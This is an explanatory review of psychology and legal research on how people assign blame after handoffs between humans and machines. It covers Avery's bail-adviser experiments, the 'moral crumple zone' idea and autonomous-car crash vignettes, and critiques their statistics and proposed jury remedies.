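# Who is blamed after a handoff: transfers between people compared with transfers between people and machines

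## What a handoff is and how people assign fault after one

A handoff is the transfer of control over a task, or of information needed for a decision, from one party to another. For example, a night nurse tells the day nurse which patients need watching, or a car that has been steering itself on a motorway warns the driver and returns control in heavy rain. If a patient then dies or the car hits someone, people may blame the sender (the party that handed over), the recipient (the party that took over), or another party, such as the hospital or the carmaker. Psychologists and legal scholars have asked whether people assign blame differently when the sender is a machine, and whether the nearest human then gets more blame than they deserve.

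### Directions and kinds of handoff

The nurses make a human-to-human handoff and the car makes a machine-to-human one. People also delegate tasks to machines, as when a driver switches on self-steering or a manager gives job applications to a program. The direction matters for blame because it determines who or what has the task when something goes wrong. A person has it after the car returns control, whereas after a delegation the machine has it and the nearest person is someone who chose to hand it over.

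Handoffs also differ in what the receiver gets. The driver in the rain receives control. The legal scholar Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, also counts a transfer of information as a handoff when the receiver must rely on it to make a decision and has no real way to check it. A judge who sets bail after reading a program's risk score receives this kind of information, and so does a junior lawyer who reads only the documents that software has selected from a case file. Many handoffs transfer both control and information. The day nurse, for example, takes over the facts about a patient and the job of caring for them.

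The recipient's position differs in each case. A driver who has taken the wheel can see the road but may not have had time to act. A judge has time and the power to ignore the score, but cannot see how the program arrived at it. Avery points out that in each case the harm would not happen without both the sender and the recipient.

### Why people take over badly from machines

Avery draws on a European Commission report to name four linked weaknesses in people who take over a task from a machine: complacency, inattention, loss of skill and over-trust.

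Complacency means checking a machine less often and less carefully because it seems to be working well. Researchers have found it in industrial control rooms, in air traffic control, in cockpits and in the grounding of a passenger ship. Reliable machines make it worse, because a person who has watched a system work thousands of times has little reason to check it closely. One review that Avery cites found complacency in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the machine's output prevented it.

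People become less attentive while a machine is in control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) notes that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, although engineers once hoped that automation would free people to think about larger decisions. Attention returns slowly. Of the driving studies Avery collects, one found that distracted drivers need more than five seconds to regain proper control, another put the minimum at eight, and a third found delays of up to forty. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds and 1.2 kilometres in forty.

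People who watch a machine do a task do not practise it themselves, so they lose skill over months and years. The better the machine is, the less practice they get, and the handoffs that remain tend to be the hard cases it could not handle. Two of the three pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft.

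Over-trust, which researchers also call automation bias, is the tendency to follow a machine's guidance despite signs that it is wrong. Clinicians have abandoned their own correct judgments to follow incorrect advice from a computer. Over-trust is the main weakness for the judge with the risk score, who faces no emergency and has lost no physical skill.

The studies behind this list date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures in seconds apply to the cars and warning signals of that period. Avery also holds that all four weaknesses affect handoffs between people. This is more plausible for over-trust than for lost skill, since the day nurse was working as a nurse the day before. If anything, then, people who take over from a machine usually start in a worse position than those who take over from a colleague, which is a reason to blame them less.

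### Blame, cause and shares of fault

Blaming someone means holding them answerable for something bad, which requires a link between the person and the event. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write, "Social perceivers blame people, not physics." An observer who sees a broken window will want an explanation, but will blame someone only after finding an agent who caused the damage.

Lawyers distinguish factual cause from proximate cause. An act is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test is too broad to determine liability on its own. In Avery's example, a murderer's mother is a factual cause of the murder, because the murderer would not exist without her. Courts therefore look among the factual causes for a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm, in a legal sense, to justify liability. They consider, among other things, whether a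 reasonable person could have foreseen the harm and whether some later act intervened. After a handoff, both sender and recipient will normally be factual causes, so who is liable depends mostly on proximate cause.

More than one party can be liable. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, so a juror's hunch about who was more at fault can directly affect how much each party owes. If the jury puts 70 per cent on a driver and 30 per cent on a carmaker, and the injured person lost $100,000, the driver owes $70,000 and the carmaker $30,000, at least where each pays only its own share.

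Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, showed that people's moral judgments can affect what they see as the cause of a problem, as well as being affected by it. In their best-known case, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are not, but they do so anyway, despite her repeated emails. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Most participants said that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not, even though each had taken one pen, because the professor had broken a rule.

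Knobe's 2010 review, *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, describes a follow-up study in which participants learned that professors always took pens and assistants never did. Participants still picked out the professor as the cause, even though his act was now the normal one. This suggests that they were not only reacting to whatever seemed unusual.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think a broken rule leads people to imagine the rule being kept, and so to notice that the harm would then not have occurred. Others think that "cause", in everyday speech, partly means "is responsible for", in which case participants are using the word correctly. Still others think people want to blame the rule-breaker and inflate his causal role to justify it. Knobe reported in 2010 that experiments had repeatedly gone against this last view, but Güver and Kneer (2025) revived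 it in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*. Across five experiments with 2,688 participants, they found that people gave a larger causal role even to someone who had broken a pointless rule, or a rule with no bearing on the harm. One of their examples is a rule that lets rollerbladers use a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. The colour of a shirt does not make a collision more likely, so it is hard to see what besides bias could explain giving the rule-breaker a larger causal role.

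### Why the operator might take the blame

When one of the parties is a machine, people may hold the human operator responsible even though the operator had limited control over the automated system. Elish gave this its best-known name, the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the damage in a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the system.

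Elish's explanation is largely about institutions. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a crash results from the interaction between the two, only the pilot can officially have failed. Journalists also settle on a culprit early. In Elish's view, these practices together keep the technology looking faultless by putting the blame on the nearest operator, whether or not anyone intends it.

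She also describes a contrasting case, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The blame fell on its software and its manufacturer, not on the technicians at the controls. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. The accidents also did not become public until nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

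Avery calls Elish's thesis compelling but her evidence anecdotal, and he doubts that it explains the judgments of people with nothing at stake, such as jurors, who have no obvious reason to protect a carmaker's technology. He proposes a psychological explanation based on perceived moral capacity, which is how far people think a party can make moral judgments, and tests it in experiments on car crashes and bail decisions. If people see wrongdoers as causes, as in the case of the pens, and do not think a machine can do wrong, they will discount the machine as a cause and blame the nearest party they think can do wrong, the operator.

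His objection applies to only part of Elish's account. Jurors can absorb the idea that the human is always in charge from rules and headlines, even if they don't want to protect anybody. The Therac-25 case is also hard for Avery to explain, because there too a morally capable person worked with a machine that was not morally capable, yet the person was not blamed.

Avery also has to explain why people blame the operator and not the company that built the machine. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reflects the usual view among philosophers and lawyers that institutions can bear moral and legal responsibility but AI systems cannot. Avery hypothesizes that people must find fault with the machine before they can blame its makers. Elish's account and Avery's could both be true, since a rule that names the pilot as responsible and a habit of looking for a moral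 agent would both lead people to blame the operator. Experiments with invented cases can test Avery's idea more easily than Elish's, because participants see no press coverage or certificates.

### Telling a bias from a pattern

Nearest-human bias is a tendency to put more fault on the person closest to the harm than that person's real control justifies. If nine people in ten blame the driver, a researcher needs some idea of how much fault the driver deserved before calling the pattern a bias, because the blame may be sound if the driver was asleep. The same requirement applies to *fumble bias*, Avery's name for over-blaming the human who takes over from a machine.

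Porter and colleagues supply part of a standard. A duty that comes with a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is instant takeover of an automated vehicle. A driver who had one second to react has not failed in any duty that was fair to impose. The standard can't give an exact percentage of blame, but we can use it to check people's judgments. A driver who had one second should get far less blame than one who had held the wheel for half an hour, so people who blame the two equally are ignoring something that matters. Güver and Kneer's grey shirt is an example of the opposite error, in which people respond to something that should not matter.

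Studies of handoffs from machines also need a comparison with handoffs between people, because participants may blame whoever held the task last, regardless of whether the sender was a machine. To test this, researchers can keep the story the same and replace the machine sender with a human one. If the recipient's share of the blame changes, the kind of sender made the difference.

That comparison cannot replace the standard, though. If people blame a judge more after advice from a program than after the same advice from a colleague, they may be too hard on the judge in the first case or too lenient in the second. If programs cannot be blameworthy, putting little blame on a program is not an error in itself. The question is then whether the program's share should go to the judge or to the people who built and bought it.

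### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read short invented cases that differ in one feature and then judge them, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A relative rating puts one party at each end of the scale. In Avery's crash study, 0 means "definitely the human driver", 100 means "definitely the AI" and 50 means equal fault. An average of 30 means that participants leaned towards blaming the driver. It does not mean that they would make the driver pay 70 per cent of the damages, because a scale with ends labelled "definitely" measures confidence as much as share of fault. A relative rating also cannot show whether participants thought the driver very guilty or the AI merely innocent. Separate ratings for each party can, since both may score 80 or both may score 10.

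Suppose participants who read about an AI sender give an average of 40, and those who read about a human sender give an average of 50. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the kind of sender made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

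Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a gap of 10 gives a d of 0.5. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' answers overlap a great deal. If the answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a random person from the higher-scoring group will give a higher answer than a random person from the other group only about 64 times in 100.

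The p-value depends heavily on the number of participants. With ten people in each group, the same 10-point gap gives a p of about 0.28, and with a hundred in each it gives about 0.0005. So when a researcher reports no significant difference between the blame put on a human sender and on a human recipient, people may have blamed the two equally, or the experiment may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

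## Bail decisions with an AI adviser and with a human adviser

Avery compared a machine sender with a human one in only one experiment, Study 2. It is about bail, the money a defendant has to put up to stay out of jail until trial. He recruited 130 Americans eligible for jury service through Prolific, a website where people answer researchers' questions for pay. He gave 65 of them a story in which an AI advises a judge, and the other 65 the same story with a human expert instead.

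In the story, one jurisdiction has been using a specially trained AI or person to recommend bail. The adviser has done extremely well in testing and in real cases and is regarded as a true expert. The judge is still "ultimately responsible", has to review every case, and may treat the recommendation as only one factor among others. Avery modelled these conditions on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use computerised risk scores as long as the score was not their only consideration. Participants also learned that judges in this jurisdiction rarely depart from the recommendation.

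Police then arrest a 26-year-old Black man and charge him with assault and battery. The adviser rates him a high risk and recommends bail of $40,000, although $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The judge sets bail at $40,000. The man cannot pay and spends significant time in jail before the court dismisses the charges. He is not arrested again over the next three years. Researchers auditing the court find the case and conclude that racial bias may explain the decision.

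The two versions match almost word for word. At one point the AI version has "the human judge" where the other has "the judge". This may draw some attention to the contrast between person and machine, but one adjective is unlikely to have had much effect.

Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the judge") to 100 ("definitely the AI" or "definitely the human expert"). The average was 37.58 for the AI adviser and 46.78 for the human one, so participants leaned further towards blaming the judge after AI advice. The 9.2-point gap is statistically significant (p = .02), with a small-to-medium effect size (Cohen's d = 0.41).

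### What the nine-point gap can mean

Avery concludes that people blame the judge more than they blame an AI adviser, but blame the judge and a human adviser equally. The evidence for the first claim is good. The average of 37.58 is well below the midpoint (p < .001), and Avery got almost the same average, 38.28, in a follow-up that gave the AI story to about 40 new participants.

The evidence for an even split is weaker. The average of 46.78 does not differ significantly from 50 (p = .25), but its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, runs from 41 to 52. If the true average were 45, an experiment with 65 people would detect the five-point lean towards the judge only a little over 40 per cent of the time. Avery writes in his abstract that fault is "equally distributed" between the two people, but his later phrase, "more equally distributed",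 is closer to what he found.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. Avery's standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 17 points for the difference between the two groups, so the adviser's being a machine might matter a great deal or hardly at all. To get a sense of scale, suppose a jury treated the averages as shares of fault, which the labels on the scale do not really justify. On an award of $100,000, the recipient would owe about $62,000 after AI advice and $53,000 after human advice. (American judges are generally immune from such suits, so the recipient here would have to be someone else, such as a doctor.)

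It is also unclear whether the gap arises because people blame the judge more or because they blame the AI less than a human expert. On a relative scale, any blame one party gains is lost by the other. Suppose that, on separate scales, people would give the judge 60 points of fault and the human expert 55. If an AI replaced the expert, they might give the judge 75 and the AI 55, blaming the judge more because a machine was involved. Or they might give the judge 60 and the AI 40, blaming the judge as much as before but the AI less than a person who gave the same advice. Either change could move a relative rating towards the judge by the same amount.

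Avery uses "fumble bias" to mean only the first of these. In the second, nobody has treated the judge unfairly. The result may still be unjust if the missing 15 points should have gone to the company that built the program or the court that bought it, but participants in Study 2 had no way to blame either.

Avery asked participants to rate the judge and the adviser separately, from "not at all at fault" to "completely at fault". However, his article does not give the average scores in each condition, so readers cannot tell whether participants blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI or blamed the AI less than the human adviser.

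Even if the judge's own score did rise, we would still need to know which score was right. This judge faced no emergency, had a duty to review each case, and received a recommendation eight times the usual amount. Porter and colleagues require that a fair duty be achievable, and checking one figure against the usual one seems achievable. Someone could therefore defend the harsher verdict and argue that participants who read about a human expert were too lenient on the judge, perhaps because deferring to a respected colleague seems more reasonable than deferring to a program. On the other hand, if people over-trust a machine with a good record and find it very hard to overrule, the duty to review may not be achievable in practice.

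All 130 people judged the same defendant, charge and sum of money. Adding participants would make the average for this story more precise, but would not show whether another story would give the same gap. The story also involves no transfer of control, since the judge controls the decision throughout and receives only a recommendation. Avery's driving studies do involve a transfer of control, but none of them has a human sender. When he writes that the bias does not come from handoffs in general, he is using an experiment about advice to interpret experiments about control.

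### Rating the adviser and the judge separately

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked participants about the adviser's moral responsibility for bail decisions. They used real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had scored for risk in 2013 and 2014. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and scores of 6 to 10 into advice to deny it. Each of 200 American participants read eight cases, four with an AI adviser and four with a human judge hired to advise. The cases covered both kinds of advice, each with defendants who did and did not commit a new crime within two years. The deciding judge always followed the advice.

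Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser from −3 to 3. One statement was that the adviser deserved blame for failing to prevent the new crime or, in another version of the survey, for violating the defendant's rights. Human advisers received 0.11 points more blame than AI advisers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of whether the adviser caused the outcome and owed compensation differed about as little. Advisers who recommended release received 0.88 points more blame than those who recommended jail, about eight times the difference between human and AI advisers.

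In a companion experiment with 194 participants, the AI or the human judge made the decision alone, and the difference in blame was only 0.03 points. But in both experiments, participants thought the AI had much less authority over the matter and much less of the required skill than the human, by 0.65 to 0.89 points.

This result counts against the idea that Avery's gap comes from people blaming the machine less. A difference of 0.11 on a seven-point scale is very small. But Lima and colleagues' design may have hidden a larger one. Each participant judged both kinds of adviser within a few minutes, whereas Avery's participants saw only one kind. Lima's participants could therefore have noticed that they were treating the same advice differently and evened out their answers. Blame was also among the lowest-rated items, which left limited room for the AI to score lower. And because participants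 did not rate the judge who made the decision, the experiment cannot show whether the judge gets more blame after AI advice.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, did ask about the judge. Their story has the opposite kind of error, in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge decided either alone or with advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. When there was advice, the judge either followed or rejected it. The main experiment had 2,765 participants in two samples representative of the US population.

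On a 100-point scale, people blamed the judge about nine points more when the judge had followed an algorithm than when the judge had decided alone. Following the probation officer's advice had a similar effect, and the source of the advice made no significant difference to the judge's blame. People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. In a further sample, the difference between following an algorithm and deciding alone was not significant.

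Ozer and colleagues tested the opposite worry from Avery's. Legal scholars had suggested that judges could follow an algorithm's advice so that they could point to the algorithm if things went wrong. The experiments did not support that idea. They also count against the idea that a judge gets noticeably more blame for following an algorithm than for following a person. With several hundred people in each condition, the researchers would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Avery's d of 0.41 in the judge's own score.

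Neither half of the gap appears clearly when researchers measure it separately. Lima and colleagues did not find that the machine adviser gets appreciably less blame, and Ozer and colleagues did not find that the judge gets appreciably more. Avery may have found a gap because his relative scale made people choose between the two parties, which added together two small differences that would each be hard to see alone. Alternatively, the real gap may be close to the bottom of the range of 1 to 17 points, since a p-value of .02 in one experiment is not strong evidence.

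A third possible explanation is that Avery's story involves suspected racial bias. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), concerns about fairness and harm increased people's blame for the designers and users of AI systems but had little or no effect on their blame for the systems themselves. If that holds for bail, the suspicion of bias would increase blame for a judge and for a human expert but hardly increase blame for an AI, which could by itself produce a gap. It would also explain why Ozer and colleagues, whose story is about a dangerous driver and does not mention race, found nothing similar. A researcher could test this by replacing the racial bias in Avery's story with an ordinary clerical error. No one appears to have published such a test, or a direct replication of Study 2.

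### Does perceived moral capacity explain it?

Avery tested his own explanation, perceived moral capacity, by asking participants to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that each party had the moral capacity necessary for the task. The average rating was 63.43 for the judge, 50.49 for the human expert and 17.62 for the AI.

The AI unsurprisingly came last, but the explanation also requires that differences in moral capacity account for differences in fault. Avery fitted a straight line to the ratings and found that parties seen as having more moral capacity were also assigned more fault (reported as β = .11, t(258) = 5.48, p = .02).

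These numbers are inconsistent. A t statistic of 5.48 with 258 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of roughly one in ten million, not .02. Software often prints an F statistic for the same kind of model, and an F of 5.48 would give a p-value of .02. Avery also prints p = .02 under his graph, so he probably labelled an F as a t. If so, moral capacity accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in fault ratings. If the t is right and the p-value is wrong, it accounts for about 10 per cent.

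The slope is also shallow. If .11 is in the scale's own points, as seems likely, a party with 10 more points of moral capacity gets about one more point of fault. The human expert and the AI are 33 points apart in moral capacity, so the predicted fault for the AI is between three and four points lower than for the expert. That difference is not negligible, but it leaves plenty of room for other causes.

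Avery's counting has another problem. The 258 degrees of freedom suggest 260 pairs of ratings, two from each participant. A simple regression treats all 260 pairs as independent, but two pairs from the same person usually are not. Someone who uses the upper end of every scale will give high scores for both fault and capacity, which creates a correlation unrelated to morality. Someone who sees fault as a fixed sum will lower one party's score after raising the other's.

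The order of the questions also matters, because participants rated fault first and moral capacity last. Someone who had just blamed the judge heavily might then rate the judge's moral capacity highly, since it would be odd to blame a person who could not have known better. Blame would then be shaping perceived capacity, rather than the reverse, but the correlation would look the same.

The judge also differed from the AI in ways other than moral capacity, such as having the last word and being described to participants as ultimately responsible. A correlation that pools judges, experts and AIs will reflect these differences as well as any effect of moral capacity. A better test would keep the kind of party fixed and change only its apparent moral capacity. For instance, a researcher could give two groups the same AI adviser, but describe it to one group as a program that adds up risk factors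 and to the other as a system that can discuss what would be fair to a defendant. The researcher could then check whether the second group assigns the judge a smaller share of the fault.

The other bail studies give the explanation mixed support. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, how much people blamed a machine depended on whether they thought blaming it would be a suitable response to the harm. That is close to Avery's idea, since someone who thinks a machine cannot do wrong will presumably see little point in blaming it. But the finding concerns only half of his claim, because people who withhold blame from a machine may instead blame the nearest human or the machine's makers, or may blame everyone less.

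The findings of Lima and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. They explain their results with a theory of blame by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, in which people first ask whether a party caused the harm. On this explanation, participants blamed the AI and the human similarly because they saw them as causes to a similar degree. But the theory also says that when a harm is unintended, people go on to ask whether the party had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. Participants thought the AI had less of an obligation and less skill, so they should have blamed it less as well, but they either did not or the difference was too small to detect. Skill and obligation are not the same as moral capacity, which Lima and colleagues did not measure. Still, participants evidently saw the machine as less of an agent than a person and blamed it about as much.

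### Telling participants why handoffs fail

If people blame the judge because they do not know how hard it is to overrule a machine, telling them might lead them to blame the judge less. Avery tested this in Study 2A with 80 new participants. About 40 read the AI story as before, and the others read it with three extra paragraphs about research on handoffs.

The extra text began with general findings that AI systems often cause failures that look like human mistakes, that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and that even doctors drop their own correct judgments to follow a machine. But participants also read that, in this particular case, it was highly unlikely that any judge could have caught the mistake, and that the judge had no way at the time to find out whether the AI was right.

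The average rose from 38.28 to 49.43, a significant change (p = .04, d = 0.48). The table shows this result beside those of Study 2. The standard deviations are calculated from Avery's standard errors.

| Study and version of the story | Participants | Average (0 = judge, 100 = adviser) | 95% confidence interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, human adviser | 65 | 46.78 | 41.28 to 52.29 | 22 |
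| Study 2, AI adviser | 65 | 37.58 | 31.87 to 43.29 | 23 |
| Study 2A, AI adviser, no explanation | about 40 | 38.28 | 32.67 to 43.88 | 18 |
| Study 2A, AI adviser, with explanation | about 40 | 49.43 | 40.50 to 58.35 | 28 |

(Avery prints 64 degrees of freedom for the group that read the explanation, which would mean 65 people. The confidence interval fits 40, so this is probably a slip carried over from Study 2. It does not affect the result.)

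Avery presents the change as a partial correction of the bias, but the explanation also gave readers new facts. In the original story, the judge reviews every case and the recommendation is far above the more standard amount, so a reasonable reader could conclude that the judge should have noticed. In the longer version, the same reader learns that the judge could not have known. Blaming the judge less is then the correct response to new evidence, just as a juror should blame a driver less after learning that the car's brakes had failed. So the drop in blame doesn't show whether the first answer was biased.

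Avery partly accepts this. He writes that he had essentially shifted the factual cause more fully onto the AI, and that when one party is overwhelmingly the cause, the case comes close to one of clear error or defective design. He concludes that moral capacity has limited influence, since strong enough facts can outweigh it. That seems right, and it is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about jurors, because people who blame the nearest human apparently still consider evidence about what that human could have done.

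Testing whether education removes a bias requires separating the general lesson from the specific facts of the case. One group could read only the research on monitoring and over-trust, with nothing about what this judge could have known. Another could read the same research before a story in which the judge had an easy way to check, such as a second score on the same page. If the lesson helps people judge better, it should reduce blame when checking was hard but not when it was easy. If it reduces blame in both cases, it has only replaced one error with another. Avery also had no group that read about a human adviser together with research on how people defer to human experts, so we don't know whether the lesson's effect is specific to machines.

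The average in the last row is near the midpoint, which means equal blame for the judge and the AI. Anyone who fully believed the text should have given the judge almost no fault, because the judge could not have detected the error. This could be better evidence of nearest-human bias than the nine-point gap, since the story specifies how much the judge could have done. But it could also be a product of the scale. A participant who thought that neither party was at fault, and that the blame belonged to the people who built or bought the program, had no better answer than 50. Separate ratings would distinguish these explanations, but again the article does not report them.

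People who read the explanation disagreed with one another more than people who did not. The standard deviation rose from about 18 points to 28, so not everyone moved to the middle. An average of 49 with a standard deviation of 28 could come from a group in which half the people answer 21 and the other half 77. Avery suggests that the explanation led some people to blame the judge even more, because people who take over from machines perform badly, while a majority moved the other way. If that is right, the explanation could make the average juror more lenient but some jurors harsher, and the outcome of a trial would depend on who was on the jury.

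### Jury instructions and split trials

Avery wants courts to act on these findings partly because the company that sells the program has less reason to remove a racial bias from it if the judge is blamed. Judges might respond to the blame by overruling the program more often, but Avery doubts that this would make bail fairer, because judges have unconscious biases of their own.

The remedy closest to Study 2A is an expert witness who explains to the jury why people struggle to overrule machines. Lawyers could call such a witness under existing rules, but the other side could cross-examine the witness and call its own expert to say that the recipient had every chance to check. Participants in the experiment read only one side, in a text that Avery wrote to be as clear as possible about who was at a disadvantage.

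Avery also proposes changing the jury instructions. Connecticut's standard instruction treats negligence as a proximate cause when it was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Avery thinks this is naive, because jurors may believe they are weighing facts when they are responding to the kind of party in front of them. He would have the instructions explain how proximate cause, factual cause, moral blame and legal liability differ from one another. Law students learn the terms this way, and the legal scholar Avani Mehta Sood has also suggested comparative instructions for jurors.

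Avery says that whether this would reduce the bias is speculation until somebody tests it. One of his own driving studies gives some reason for doubt, because participants who read short definitions of factual and proximate cause gave nearly the same answer for both. A fuller explanation from a judge might work better than two sentences in an online survey. But if people apply all the terms alike because they have already decided who was at fault, better definitions will not help much. For regulators, Avery suggests short rules of thumb that focus their attention on what each party did rather than what each party is.

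Avery's boldest suggestion is to split the trial, as was done in the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Studies had found no evidence that it caused birth defects, but jurors felt for the parents of disabled children and seemed willing to award damages anyway. The trial judge, Carl Rubin, had the jury decide first whether the drug caused the defects. They would consider whether the manufacturer was liable and how much it owed only if they found that it did. Avery argues that jurors in a handoff case could likewise settle causation first, concentrating on what is known about human performance, before perceived moral capacity could sway them.

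This fits poorly with Avery's own theory, which starts from the claim that moral judgments affect what people see as a cause. If that is right, perceived moral capacity already affects how jurors decide causation, and putting that question first does not keep it out. In the Bendectin trials, the bias came from sympathy for the families, and a court can discuss a drug's chemistry without discussing their suffering. After a handoff, the bias supposedly comes from one party being a person and the other a machine, and no court could hide that from jurors who have to decide what each of them did.

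The causation question is also different. Whether Bendectin causes birth defects has a yes-or-no answer, and a "no" ends the case. In Avery's bail story, both parties were causes, because the man would have faced lower bail if either the adviser had recommended it or the judge had insisted on it. Deciding only factual cause in a first stage would therefore settle almost nothing. A useful first stage would have to determine how much each party contributed, which is very close to the question participants answered in Study 2.

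Avery's participants all answered alone, so he did not test any of these proposals on people who deliberate together, as jurors do. He points out that research on group discussion is notoriously inconsistent, but that groups often end up with a more extreme view than their members started with. Twelve jurors who each lean slightly towards blaming the judge could blame the judge much more after discussing the case.

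## Cars with two drivers, human or machine

Avery's bail scale measured blame for the judge relative to the adviser, so it could not show whether participants blamed the judge more or the machine less. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, avoided this problem by asking about each party separately. Their stories describe car crashes, and one of the cars has two human drivers, so we can compare a person who shares the driving with a machine to one who shares it with another person. The 2018 paper reports three studies, and the team added two more before publishing the work in a journal in 2020.

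### One crash in four kinds of car

Each car has a main driver and a monitor, who watches and can override the main driver's decisions. Either can be a person or a machine, which gives four kinds of car. Two of them resemble real systems. Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving while a person supervises, and Toyota's Guardian leaves the driving to a person but can step in. The cars with two people or two machines serve as comparisons, although the two-person car resembles a driving-school car with a second set of pedals.

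In the main story, the car rounds a bend on a mountain road and a man is walking in the lane ahead. The brakes fail. The main driver could save the man by moving into the other lane, which is empty, but decides not to. The monitor could override that decision but also decides not to, and the car kills the man. In a *missed intervention* like this one, the main driver errs and the monitor fails to correct the error.

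In the other story, a *bad intervention*, the man is walking in the other lane. The main driver correctly stays on course, but the monitor overrides the main driver, steers into the other lane and kills the man. Only the monitor has made a mistake.

Study 1 had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about one kind of car and judged both stories, rating from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. Answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. "Blame" below means the pooled rating.

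| Main driver and monitor | Both err: main driver | Both err: monitor | Only monitor errs: main driver | Only monitor errs: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 21.4 | 84.2 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.4 | 19.3 | 83.9 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 | 22.1 | 81.1 |

### Blaming the machine less

When both drivers erred, participants blamed a machine less if its partner was human. In the car with two machines, the machines' blame ratings averaged 68.0. A machine main driver with a human monitor was rated 57.2, or 10.8 points lower, and a machine monitor with a human main driver was rated 53.4, or 14.6 points lower. The machines did exactly the same thing in each case, and only the partner changed. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

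Human drivers received about the same blame whether they shared the car with a machine or another person. A human main driver's blame score was 77.7 with a machine and 73.5 with a person, while a human monitor's was 72.7 with a machine and 74.0 with a person. The published confidence intervals imply a range of roughly −0.4 to 8.6 for the main driver's four-point difference, so it could easily be noise. The real range is probably wider, because the researchers seem to have treated each participant's two answers, on blame and cause, as independent, although someone who blames a driver heavily will usually also call that driver a major cause.

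Averaged over the two cars that paired a human with a machine, participants gave the human 75.2 points of blame and the machine 55.3, a gap of 20 points. Nearly six of those points reflect a difference between the unmixed cars, where participants blamed two humans somewhat more than two machines. About 13 more arise because participants blamed a machine less when its partner was human, and only about one because they blamed a human more when the partner was a machine. There is therefore little sign here of a fumble bias in Avery's strict sense.

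Participants blamed the machine less, but they did not blame the person more to make up for it. The two drivers' ratings add up to 147 for the car with two humans and 136 for the car with two machines, but only about 130 for each mixed car. Participants may have wanted to assign the remaining blame to the manufacturer, but Study 1 did not measure this.

A relative rating would have hidden these results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that a bank employee's share of responsibility for a lending error was larger when the employee worked with an AI than with a human colleague, but they used relative ratings.

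The comparison with the two-person car has a flaw, though. In that car, the story calls the human monitor a "secondary driver", and participants learn that both drivers need a licence. When a machine drives, the story calls the monitor the "sole passenger". People may expect less of a passenger, so the monitor's blame beside a machine might have been higher if the wording had matched. The small rise appeared for the main driver, who is plainly a driver in both versions.

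As a second check, Study 2 compared the two mixed cars with cars that have only one driver. When both drivers in a mixed car could have saved the man and neither did, sharing the job reduced blame for both the person and the machine, but much more for the machine. The person's blame score was 75.7 when driving alone, 72.8 as main driver beside a machine, and 70.2 as monitor beside a machine. The machine's score was 75.6 when driving alone, 59.5 as main driver beside a person, and 48.5 as monitor beside a person.

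One result in Study 2 looks more like nearest-human bias. Participants gave about 30 points of blame to the passenger of a fully automated car, who had no part in any decision. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see a passenger as accepting some responsibility by getting in. An ordinary car, or its manufacturer, got only 18 points when a human driver swerved into the man for no reason. (It got 36 in the other story, but there the brakes had failed.)

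### When only the machine errs

People blamed a machine monitor that wrongly swerved into the man almost as much (83.9) as a human monitor who did the same beside a machine (86.9). If they thought that blaming a machine made no sense, they should have blamed it much less, whatever its partner did. The result is hard to reconcile with Avery's explanation from perceived moral capacity. It also fits poorly with *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press statement on the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which suggests that the public absolves machines because it does not yet see them as agents that can act freely.

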